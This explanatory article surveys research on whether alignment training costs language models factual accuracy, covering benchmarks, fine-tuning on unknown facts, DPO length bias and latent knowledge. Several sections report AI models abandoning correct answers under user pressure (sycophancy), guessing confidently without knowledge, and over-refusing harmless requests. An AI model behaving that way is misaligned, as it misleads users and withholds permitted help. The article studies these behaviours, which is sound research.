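# Is the Factuality Cost of Aligning Language Models Unavoidable?

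## What is the factuality cost of alignment, and how is it measured?

The factuality cost of alignment is the factual accuracy that a language model can lose when developers train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The model may give fewer correct answers than before, state more falsehoods, or both. Researchers treat this cost as one part of the *alignment tax*, which is any performance a model loses through such training. They disagree about whether the loss is avoidable, partly because the same model can look better on one test of factuality and worse on another.

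### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. This stage is called *pretraining*, and it produces a *base model*. Most of the facts that the model can later state come from pretraining. But a base model continues text, so it may not answer a request. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's base model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a time-travelling frog, and it produced three more story assignments.

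*Alignment training* turns the base model into an assistant. Ouyang and colleagues began with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which they trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that hired contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the team named the resulting model InstructGPT.

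*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) has the same goal as RLHF but needs no separate reward model. It trains the language model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. RLHF and DPO are both forms of *preference optimisation*. Neither checks answers against the facts unless someone builds that check into the preferences.

Alignment training also teaches a model to decline to answer. *Abstention* means declining because the model does not know the answer. A *safety refusal* means declining because the request looks harmful, and it is an *over-refusal* if the request was harmless. The user gets no answer in any of these cases, so a careless evaluator counts them together. A *hallucination* is a false statement that the model presents as fact.

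### Where the term "alignment tax" comes from

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, examined whether aligned models, defined as helpful, honest and harmless, might be weaker than raw ones. The researchers used a mild intervention, a long prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, and compared scores with and without it. They also trained models to behave as if the prompt were there. On two tests of Python programming, reported under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", the prompt lowered the scores of the smaller models and raised those of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, models of all sizes did slightly worse with the prompt, though changes in formatting affected the score far more. Askell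 and colleagues added that heavier alignment methods might well reduce performance.

Ouyang and colleagues then found a tax from actual training. After RLHF, their models scored below GPT-3 on answering questions about a given passage (SQuAD and DROP), picking the likeliest continuation of a scene (HellaSwag), and translating French to English. They wanted to avoid such losses because a tax gives people a reason to prefer unaligned models. To reduce them, they mixed further training on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. This shrank the losses on every dataset and put the model above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

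None of those four tests requires a model to recall a fact from memory. On the team's measures of truthfulness, InstructGPT did better than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often, although elsewhere in the paper the team calls the improvement small. So the original alignment tax was not a factuality cost, and citing it as evidence of one is a mistake.

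The AI safety community also uses the term more broadly. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a forum where much of that community writes, counts extra developer time and computing power as well as lost performance. The entry describes two extremes: "No Tax", where an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, and "Max Tax", where alignment makes a system useless.

### The tax as a difference between two scores

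For lost performance, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, give the plain definition:

Δ = (score before alignment) − (score after alignment)

A positive Δ is a tax and a negative one is a bonus. The same training method can produce different values of Δ, depending on the starting model, the test used, and how safe the model is after training.

The measured factuality cost depends on the starting model's prior alignment and its size. Sun and colleagues started with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which their developers had already aligned. Their Δ therefore measures the effect of a further round of safety training and excludes any loss from the first. They also applied the same safety fine-tuning to three Qwen models of different sizes and tested them on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The smallest model fell from 0.69% correct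 to 0.09%, the middle one from 1.48% to 0.37%, and the largest from 3.33% to 0.79%. The largest model lost the most percentage points, but the smallest lost the greatest share of its original score.

The choice of test matters even more. These are the results of safety fine-tuning on the Llama model:

| Test | Before | After | Δ in points | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short questions, no options given) | 1.90 | 0.72 | 1.18 | 62% |
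| MMLU (multiple choice, many school and university subjects) | 71.07 | 70.00 | 1.07 | 1.5% |
| GPQA (multiple choice, graduate-level science) | 22.90 | 24.58 | −1.68 | none |

The damage looks trivial on MMLU, but on SimpleQA the model appears to have lost most of its recall. GPQA is not reliable evidence here because both scores are close to the 25% expected from blind guessing on its four-option questions. The SimpleQA result also deserves some caution because the scores are so low to begin with.

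The factuality losses of two methods can be compared fairly only at the same level of safety, because a method can lose less factuality simply by aligning the model less. The same fine-tuning raised the Llama model's score on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to harmful requests, from 56.59 to 97.27. When Sun and colleagues blended the weights from before and after training, the SimpleQA score recovered to 1.43, but the StrongREJECT score dropped to 77.34.

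### FActScore, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA

Most of the evidence on factuality comes from a few tests, and three of them measure quite different things.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) built *FActScore* to measure the *factual precision* of long answers, which is the share of a model's claims that are correct. They prompt a model to write a person's biography, split the text into *atomic facts* (short statements with one piece of information each), and check each one against Wikipedia. If Wikipedia supports 18 of an answer's 30 atomic facts, the answer scores 60%. The model's FActScore is its average score over all the prompts it responds to.

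*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source reworking of the method, restates its assumptions: whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, the source does not contradict itself, and all facts count equally. Equal weighting lets a correct nationality offset an invented prize. The score also depends on which people are chosen, as ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% when the subjects became more obscure.

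FActScore doesn't measure recall. It averages only over the prompts a model answers, and a short, safe biography can score higher than a detailed one. When human annotators checked the facts, InstructGPT scored 42.5% and ChatGPT 58.3%, but ChatGPT had declined 14.2% of the prompts and InstructGPT only 0.5%. Min and colleagues presume that declining helped ChatGPT's score. Brevity did not help it, since ChatGPT's biographies contained more facts on average, about 35 compared with InstructGPT's 26.

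*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short-answer questions. Each question, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010, has a single answer that does not change over time. The OpenAI team kept a question only if two people independently reached the same answer and at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong. The questions were chosen to be hard, which helps explain the very low scores of the small models above. The team estimates that around 3% of the questions are faulty.

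A grading model marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Factual recall* is the share of all questions answered correctly, and a second measure, close to precision, is the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two. Wei and colleagues also discuss scores that subtract points for wrong answers. A hedged false answer still counts as incorrect. By the definition of the grades, "I don't know" and a safety refusal would both count as not attempted, so the test alone cannot show why a model declined.

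The same questions can also measure *calibration*, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A perfectly calibrated model would be right on 75% of the questions for which it states 75% confidence. The models that the team asked to state their confidence consistently overstated it.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) differs from the other measures. It contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because they hold a false belief, for instance about whether cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. To select 437 of these, Lin and colleagues tested candidate questions on GPT-3 and discarded any that it consistently answered correctly. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always answered "No comment" would score 100% for truthfulness. They therefore rate informativeness separately. The best GPT-3 setup was truthful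 on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, compared with 94% and 87% for a human participant.

This makes TruthfulQA a poor test of stored knowledge. Within a model family, the larger models generally scored worse on it, yet they scored better on similarly worded trivia questions that did not involve a misconception. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 explained what a mirror is, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. The largest model is unlikely to have stored fewer facts, but it had learned more thoroughly what people write about mirrors. Askell and colleagues also found that putting a few TruthfulQA examples into the prompt raised scores a great deal, without changing the model's weights, where its knowledge is stored. A gain on TruthfulQA after alignment can therefore mean that the model has stopped repeating folklore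 or has become more guarded. Either may be welcome, but the gain does not measure how many facts the model can still produce.

### One model, several verdicts

Suppose we ask a model the same 100 questions before alignment (Model A) and after it (Model B). Model A answers all 100 and gets 50 right. Model B answers 60, gets 45 of them right and declines the other 40.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Verdict on B |
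|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (correct out of 100 asked) | 50% | 45% | worse |
| Precision (correct out of those answered) | 50% | 75% | better |
| False answers | 50 | 15 | better |
| F-score | 50% | 56% | better |
| Truthful in TruthfulQA's sense (nothing false asserted) | 50% | 85% | better |

Whether B shows a "tax" depends on which row is used to measure it. A user who can check every answer loses five correct ones and gains little, but for a user who acts on answers without checking, 35 fewer false answers may matter far more than the five correct ones lost.

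Recall alone also doesn't show what kind of change took place. Suppose Model C answers all 100 questions and gets 45 right. Its recall equals B's, but it makes 55 false statements, compared with B's 15. Even the full totals don't show whether training damaged the facts behind B's five missing answers or B still has those facts but declines to give them.

Real models can differ in the same way. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38.2% of questions correctly, got 60.8% wrong and declined 1%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also from 2024, answered 28.9% correctly, got 36.1% wrong and declined 35%. GPT-4o therefore had higher recall, while Claude had higher precision (44.5% against 38.0%). This gap doesn't measure the factuality cost of alignment, because it compares two companies' products rather than one model before and after training. It does show that the F-score doesn't consistently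 favour either guessing or declining. Here it is slightly higher for the model that guesses (38.4% against 35.0%), while in the invented example it is higher for the one that declines.

### What "unavoidable" could mean

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) write in *FLAME* that alignment methods for instruction following may make models' answers longer and more detailed but "inevitably encourage hallucination". Their pilot experiment lends this some support, since training on unfamiliar facts made a model less accurate. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) take the opposite view in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on how evaluation and safety measures fail. They argue that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together "rather than an assumption of unavoidable utility loss".

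The two statements conflict less than their wording suggests. The *FLAME* sentence describes methods whose main goal is helpfulness, while the survey's sentence concerns reasoning and usefulness in general and does not single out factual accuracy. *FLAME* also evidently treats at least part of the loss as avoidable, since it offers a modified method that scores 5.6 points higher on FActScore than standard alignment while following instructions about as well. That gain is measured against standard alignment, so it does not show that the method eliminates the loss.

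"Unavoidable" can also refer to three different claims. The strict claim is that one can prove, from stated assumptions about models and training, that any method reaching a certain level of helpfulness or safety must lose some accuracy. Experiments cannot establish this, and a proof would apply only where its assumptions hold.

A weaker claim is that every study so far has found a loss of factuality. One well-measured exception would refute it, but whether a model counts as an exception depends on the test, as Model B shows.

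The last claim is that developers could perhaps avoid the loss, but only by spending more on data, labour or computing power than the lost accuracy is worth to them, or by accepting a less safe model. The wider sense of "tax" matters here because a developer can reduce the performance loss by putting in more effort. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that the RLHF run for their largest model, with pretraining text mixed in, used less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3. Mixing in that text recovered most, but not all, of the lost performance. A developer might reasonably stop there, and the remaining loss would then persist even if it could have been avoided.

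## How does ordinary alignment training make a model state more falsehoods?

Alignment training can add falsehoods in two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers that contain facts it does not know, which may teach it to make claims without knowing whether they are true. Preference optimisation often rewards long, detailed answers, and the extra detail includes claims the model cannot support. The original experiments date from 2024 and used models that are now outdated, such as Llama 2 and PaLM 2, but researchers have since repeated some of the work on newer models.

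### Imitating answers the model could not have written

Suppose a contractor writes a training biography of a minor actress and gives her birthplace. SFT changes the model's weights to make each token of that text more probable. If the base model's weights already encode the birthplace, the model mainly learns that a biography should mention one. If they don't, SFT still pushes the model towards naming the right town. The model can memorise that one fact, or it can learn more generally to name a plausible town wherever a biography calls for a birthplace. Nothing in the training discourages the more general behaviour, because the contractor's answers never leave the birthplace out.

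Ordinary training data contains a fair number of facts that the model doesn't already know. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of one such dataset a small base model, Qwen 3 4B, already knew. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to split 3,468 crowd-written answers from the Open Assistant collection into claims, and to write five questions about each claim that depends on knowledge. The base model answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions drew a matching answer and at most two drew a contradicting one. By this fairly lenient rule, the model knew 79.4% of the claims and did not know about a fifth.

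### The biography pilot

In a pilot experiment for *FLAME*, Lin and colleagues tested the effect of such material on Llama-2 7B using one task, writing biographies. The training set covered 500 people and the test set covered 183. To get training answers better than the model's own, they used *retrieval*, in which a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval raised the base model's FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. They then trained the model on the better biographies and tested it without the documents.

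| Model | Training answers | FActScore | Correct facts per biography | False facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base with retrieval | none | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT | the model's own | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT | retrieval-based | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO | the model's own, the more accurate preferred | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO | retrieval-based preferred to the model's own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

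Training on more accurate answers made the model less accurate, though the effect was modest with SFT. The two fine-tuned models stated almost the same number of correct facts, and the 2.2-point gap came from about two extra false facts per biography. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers also lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, so unfamiliar facts don't explain the whole drop.

The effect is much larger with DPO. The model that learnt to prefer retrieval-based answers made about 11 more claims per biography than the base model, yet fewer of its claims were correct. The likely cause is the contrast between the paired answers. The same model wrote both, and they differed mainly in the detail that came from the documents. DPO therefore pushed the model towards that kind of detail, but at test time it had no documents to take it from. Copying the length of the preferred answers can't alone explain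 the extra claims, because the biographies written with retrieval contained slightly fewer facts than the base model's own.

Part of the gain to 41.6, the best result in the table, may come from fitting the metric, because Lin and colleagues used FActScore both to choose the preferred answers and to grade the trained model.

### New facts at the expense of old ones

A biography mixes facts that the model could already state correctly with facts it couldn't, which makes it hard to see how training affected each kind. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used short questions built from a database of facts, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, and first tested which ones Google's PaLM 2-S base model could answer correctly.

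For each question they wrote ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen examples. From every prompt they took one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the likeliest next token, and 16 answers with some randomness. That gave 170 attempts per question and four categories:

- *HighlyKnown*: every greedy answer is correct (24% of questions).
- *MaybeKnown*: some greedy answers are correct (23%).
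- *WeaklyKnown*: no greedy answer is correct, but at least one random answer is (17%).
- *Unknown*: all 170 attempts fail (36%).

The team then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions. They stopped some runs when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data. They let others run for 50 passes, by which time the model reproduced every training answer.

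The model learnt the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. At the early stopping point it had learnt most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy. The harm came later, as the model went on to learn them. Across all the runs, a simple formula accounted for 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

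accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learnt ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learnt ÷ all examples)

So learning a batch of Unknown facts cost about as much as learning an equal batch of known ones gained. Training sets drawn from a single category show what the model lost:

| Training examples | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown test questions, early stop | HighlyKnown test questions, 50 passes |
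|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

Fifty training passes over familiar facts did almost no damage, but after fifty passes over Unknown facts, the model wrongly answered 44% of the test questions that the base model had got right with every prompt. The model always gave an answer in this experiment, so false statements rose as recall fell.

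Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the Unknown examples with "I don't know" in a training set that was half Unknown. The model was then right on 61.8% of the questions it chose to answer, both at the early stop and after 50 passes. With the original answers, accuracy was 43.0% at the early stop and 38.8% after 50 passes. But at the early stop, the model trained on the relabelled examples answered only 58.7% of questions, so it got about 36 of every 100 questions asked right, compared with 43 for the model trained on the original answers.

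The study used one model and short answers, and its worst results came from training far past the point where early stopping would have ended it. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. On the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on other facts that the base model reliably knew peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learnt the unknown facts. With training on known facts only, accuracy stayed at about 96%. The larger models showed the same pattern.

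Becker and colleagues extended the test to long answers. They took the Open Assistant answers, removed every claim that Qwen 3 4B could not consistently recall, and trained on the rest. On 500 biographies, the share of claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 36.0% after standard SFT to 56.2%. However, the number of supported claims fell by half, and the model declined to write 252 of the biographies, up from 4. The rewriting step could turn a training answer into a refusal if too little of it remained, so this comparison combines the effects of removing unknown claims and of training the model to refuse. Becker and colleagues therefore ran another experiment that varied only the share of known claims in the training data, and report that it reproduced the effect.

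Their results support *FLAME*'s explanation of the problem more than its proposed solution. Replacing the human answers with the base model's own, as *FLAME* suggests, did not improve the supported share (34.0%). A base model also makes things up, and training on its answers can reinforce its mistakes.

### What the model does when it has no answer

The experiments on forgetting concern facts that the base model had learned. Fine-tuning also determines how a model responds to questions whose answers it never learned. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argued in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that the model falls back on the kind of answer that its fine-tuning data paired with unfamiliar questions.

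Their reasoning starts from the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For a familiar question, the model can reduce its loss by retrieving the answer. For an unfamiliar one it can't, but it can still do better than chance by learning which answers such questions tend to have. The best it can do without looking at the question is

P = the distribution of answers that minimises the total loss over all unfamiliar training examples.

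Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess". In SFT it is simply the mix of answers that the unfamiliar examples carried.

They tested the idea on Llama-2 7B by changing only the answers to unfamiliar training examples. On MMLU, when the correct answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D, the trained model gave the four letters about equal probability on unfamiliar test questions. When half of the unfamiliar training questions had the answer B and half had C, that model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions moved towards an even split between the two. On familiar questions, both models still favoured the correct letter.

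They then used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second model, trained to answer "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question, increasingly abstained instead. A third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to questions at random, and it abstained at about the same rate whether or not it could answer the question. The number of abstentions in the training data therefore matters less than whether they are assigned to questions the model can't answer.

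A human-written training set usually pairs obscure questions with confident, specific answers, so a model trained on it will tend to answer obscure questions the same way, even when it lacks the knowledge to support its answer. Kang and colleagues tested models trained for one task at a time, and they acknowledge that many real questions are only partly familiar to a model.

### A habit of guessing, or interference between facts?

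Gekhman and colleagues suspected that a habit of guessing also explains the loss of known facts. They point out that training on unknown facts of some kinds, such as locations, also lowered accuracy on kinds of fact missing from the training set. That effect was smaller, with a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3.

Kaplan and colleagues propose instead that new facts overwrite old ones the model represents similarly. They taught Qwen 2.5 invented facts that each linked a place to a country. Some places had name-like labels made from pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learnt both kinds completely. With a million name-like facts, accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points from its peak, while with the random identifiers it never dropped by more than 4. If the model had merely learnt to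 answer without knowledge, both sets should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts.

The paper also gives a mathematical model of why similarity matters. It treats the network as a memory *W* that links an internal representation of each subject, *k*, to a direction for each answer, *u*. The score of answer *y* for subject *x* is

s(y, x) = uᵧᵀ W kₓ

and the model gives the answer with the highest score. One training step on a new fact, with subject *j* and answer *a*, changes the score of *y* for an old subject *h* by

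change = η ⟨uᵧ, uₐ − ū⟩ × ⟨kⱼ, kₕ⟩

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer direction under the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets measure how far two directions align. The first factor is the strength of the push towards the new answer, and the second is the overlap between the two subjects. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. The push on Milan from a random identifier is close to zero.

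The results for names with intermediate resemblance fit this account. With 10,000 new facts, the loss was 2.1 points for random identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for two kinds of mixed name, and 10.3 for the most name-like. These results don't quite rule out a habit of guessing, which might also spread more to questions that more closely resemble the training examples. But Kaplan and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of real places shifted about twice as far when it learnt facts with name-like identifiers as when it learnt facts with random ones, which favours interference.

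The two explanations can apply to different errors. Interference accounts well for wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, and Kang's blind guess accounts for wrong answers to questions it could never answer. Ordinary SFT data can cause both kinds of error.

### Rewards that favour detail

Preference optimisation can also make a model state more falsehoods by rewarding longer answers. Each comparison of two answers produces a single verdict that combines relevance, clarity, completeness and accuracy. A longer answer looks more complete, and a false detail in it is hard to spot without checking. If longer answers win often enough, training makes the model write more, and it fills the extra space with further claims.

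Lin and colleagues observed this in Llama-2 70B. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers, then used the fine-tuned model itself to score answers for how well they followed instructions, and trained it further on the resulting pairs with DPO. Judged by GPT-4, the new model's answers beat the old model's 72.9% of the time on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. They were also 64% longer there, and 22% longer on biographies. The counts below are averages per answer, before and after DPO:

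| Test prompts | FActScore | Correct facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 183 biographies | 44.7 → 42.3 | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 |
| 241 factual prompts from AlpacaEval | 38.6 → 41.6 | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 |
| 141 knowledge-heavy prompts (FAVA) | 54.4 → 52.9 | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 |

False facts increased on all three tests, but so did correct ones. On biographies, DPO added 3.5 correct facts and 8.2 false ones, so fewer than a third of the added claims were right. On the factual AlpacaEval prompts, slightly more than half of the added claims were right, and precision rose. Longer answers therefore don't always lower precision. The effect depends on how many correct facts the model can add beyond the obvious ones, and for a little-known person there may be none.

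### Rewards that count accuracy

If alignment training makes a model state more falsehoods because of what the reward measures, rewarding accuracy should reduce them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *The Dawn After the Dark* that it can. They started with Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, which had already been through SFT. GPT-4 listed the false statements in a model's answers and rewrote the answers to remove them. The team trained a reward model to prefer the corrected versions and then applied reinforcement learning.

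The share of Alpaca's answers with at least one falsehood fell from 65% to 55% on open-domain questions and from 79% to 64% on education. In science it fell only from 48% to 47%, and the average share of false claims per answer rose slightly. Vicuna improved by 11 points on open-domain questions and by one to three points elsewhere. Li and colleagues also noticed that the answers became more concise, the opposite of what happened in *FLAME*.

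This result shows that RLHF doesn't have to increase hallucination. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which nobody corrects the answers fact by fact before training the reward model. GPT-4 also judged the final answers, so the models may partly have learnt to give answers that GPT-4 accepts, although its judgements matched human annotators' more than 91% of the time in every domain.

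Even a reward for accuracy can be inaccurate if the reward model lacks the relevant knowledge. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, which included true claims that Llama-2 7B could not have verified. This reward model learnt to give unfamiliar claims high scores, and it greatly overrated what Llama-2 7B wrote on obscure subjects. They trained another on Llama-2 7B's own answers. Most of the claims in those answers are false when the subject is unfamiliar to Llama-2 7B, so the second reward model learnt to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

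| Training | True claims in biographies | True claims in film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| RL, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| RL, reward model trained on the model's own answers | 64% | 80% |

The penalty for abstaining also affects whether a model guesses. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues gave a model +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a guess with probability *p* of being right earns 5*p* − 3 on average. If abstaining also scores −3, guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero, but if abstaining scores 0, guessing is better only when *p* is above 60%. On unfamiliar questions, the models trained with a penalty for abstaining guessed, and the others abstained. A reward model that scores "I don't know" as an unhelpful answer creates the same incentive to guess, whether or not its designers intended that.

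### Agreeable models

A preference for agreement can also produce falsehoods. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The study used 1,000 MMLU questions that every model answered correctly at first, then challenged the answer with one of 11 replies, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". Because each model first gave the right answer, a switch to a wrong one can't come from never having known the fact.

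Open training recipes let researchers see when this behaviour appears. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, comes with separate copies of the model after SFT, DPO, and a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. The institute's later OLMo 3 models follow the same sequence. In OLMo 3 7B, the rate of giving way rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO and stayed about the same after RLVR.

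DPO teaches a model whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, and here that included a tendency to agree, because of which models had written the answers. For about half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give way under pressure. No single pair displayed this tendency. Blank and colleagues found only 11 examples, out of roughly 260,000, in which a user corrected a fact, and none showed a model giving up a correct answer.

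Swapping the labels confirmed this. After training on those pairs alone, the model gave way 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the team made the small model's answers the preferred ones. Across 15 further models, the log ratio of the two teachers' rates predicted the student's rate (R² = 0.76). Fine-tuning on the preferred answers without the rejected ones produced less than half the increase.

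The official Tulu 3 8B model became slightly less likely to give way under pressure after DPO. Its developers had collected answers from a varied pool of models and had GPT choose between them. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with pairs from the two Qwen models, the model gave way more than twice as often. So DPO doesn't have to make a model give way more often, but a common and convenient way of producing its training data does. The measure covers only resistance to pressure on multiple-choice questions, not tone, and a model might be warm and still hold to a correct answer.

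### How large the cost is, and at which stage it appears

In the Llama-2 70B experiment on long answers, the base model scored 53.1 on biographies, with 15.3 correct and 13.5 false facts in each. SFT lowered the score to 44.7 and DPO lowered it to 42.3, so more than three-quarters of the drop came from SFT. After both stages, the model stated 60% more correct facts than the base model and about two and a half times as many false ones. These totals don't suggest that it knew less. Prompting may explain part of the difference, because the base model had five example biographies to follow, which could have kept its answers short. Unknown facts explain only some of the SFT loss, because a version that Lin and colleagues trained on the base model's own answers still scored 48.5, below the original 53.1.

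SFT seems to reduce factual accuracy less on short questions. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Qwen 2.5 model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions and answers, and tested it on related facts that they kept out of training. Accuracy fell by about 2.5 points, from 82.0% in the base model to 79.5% at the end of training, while the model's AlpacaEval score rose from 38.8% to 50.5%. Kaplan and colleagues highlight a fall of 7.4 points, but they measure it from the highest accuracy reached during any of the training runs.

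Current recipes expose models to more unfamiliar material than these experiments did. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the SFT stage of OLMo 3 7B Instruct uses about 2.2 million examples, some of them written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Those models can almost certainly recall many facts that a 7-billion-parameter model cannot.

Full post-training can still do much better than simple SFT. Becker and colleagues compared their fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B with the instruct model of the same size, which its developer, Alibaba, had put through full post-training. On the 500 biographies, the simple SFT model made 5,061 supported claims and about 9,000 unsupported ones. Alibaba's model made 6,100 supported claims and about 4,000 unsupported ones. It declined 243 of the biographies, so it made more supported claims while writing about roughly half as many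 people. Alibaba used different data and several more training steps, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them made the difference, or how either model compares with the base model they started from.

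## Is the pretrained knowledge erased, or present but not expressed?

Suppose a base model correctly names a minor actress's birthplace but names the wrong town after alignment training. Training may have erased the fact from the model's weights, or the fact may still be there without determining the answer. Experiments have found a good deal of knowledge that models hold but don't express, and some loss that brief retraining doesn't reverse. But none of the experiments below tracks the facts that a model gets wrong only after an ordinary alignment run.

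If training erases facts, developers have to protect those facts during training, because afterwards they can only teach the model the facts again or supply them from documents. If the facts survive, developers may be able to recover them later with a little more training or a better way of choosing between candidate answers.

Researchers can look for a missing fact in three ways. They can train a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes text) to predict whether an answer is correct. They can randomly sample many answers to the same question. Or they can briefly retrain the model on some of the old facts and test it on others, so that the retraining doesn't teach it the test answers.

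| Test | Prediction if the fact is erased | Prediction if the fact is present but not expressed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal probe | The probe ranks the correct answer no better than a guess would | The probe ranks the correct answer above wrong ones |
| Repeated sampling | The correct answer appears only by luck | The correct answer may appear now and then |
| Brief retraining on other facts | The missing fact does not return | The missing fact returns |

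Recovering a fact is stronger evidence than failing to recover it, since a probe may be too simple to find the fact and a retraining run may be too short. A fact can also be partly lost. If new facts interfere with similar old ones, as Kaplan and colleagues proposed, the model can stop ranking the correct answer first while still retaining most of the association between that answer and the subject.

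### Where facts sit before and after alignment

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the activations of the base Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B models with those of their aligned versions, including versions post-trained with SFT only.

To find where a model stores a fact, the researchers gave it a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded its activations. They then gave it a false statement that differed only in the subject, "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one activation with its counterpart from the true statement. If this moved the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that activation carried relevant knowledge. They repeated the swap at every layer and token to map which activations affected the output.

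The maps of the base and fully aligned Llama models were almost the same, with correlations of 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements, including one drawn from facts in the SFT data. Copying activations from the base model into the aligned model worked almost every time, but copying in the other direction often failed. The aligned model could therefore still use the base model's representations of facts, and it had developed new ones that the base model could not use.

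Du and colleagues rescaled each map to its own range and set the lower half to zero before comparing the maps. If alignment had weakened every effect in the same proportion, the rescaled maps would look identical, so similar maps don't prove that the model stores the facts as strongly after alignment as before.

The team also calculated a *truthfulness direction*, the difference between a model's average activations on true and on false statements. A probe based on the base model's direction worked about as well on the aligned Llama as one based on the aligned model's own direction. It classified 95.9% of statements about cities correctly, compared with 94.7% for the aligned model's own probe, and the gap stayed below four points on all six sets. Adding the base model's direction to the aligned model's activations flipped its true-or-false answers about as effectively as adding the aligned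 model's own direction.

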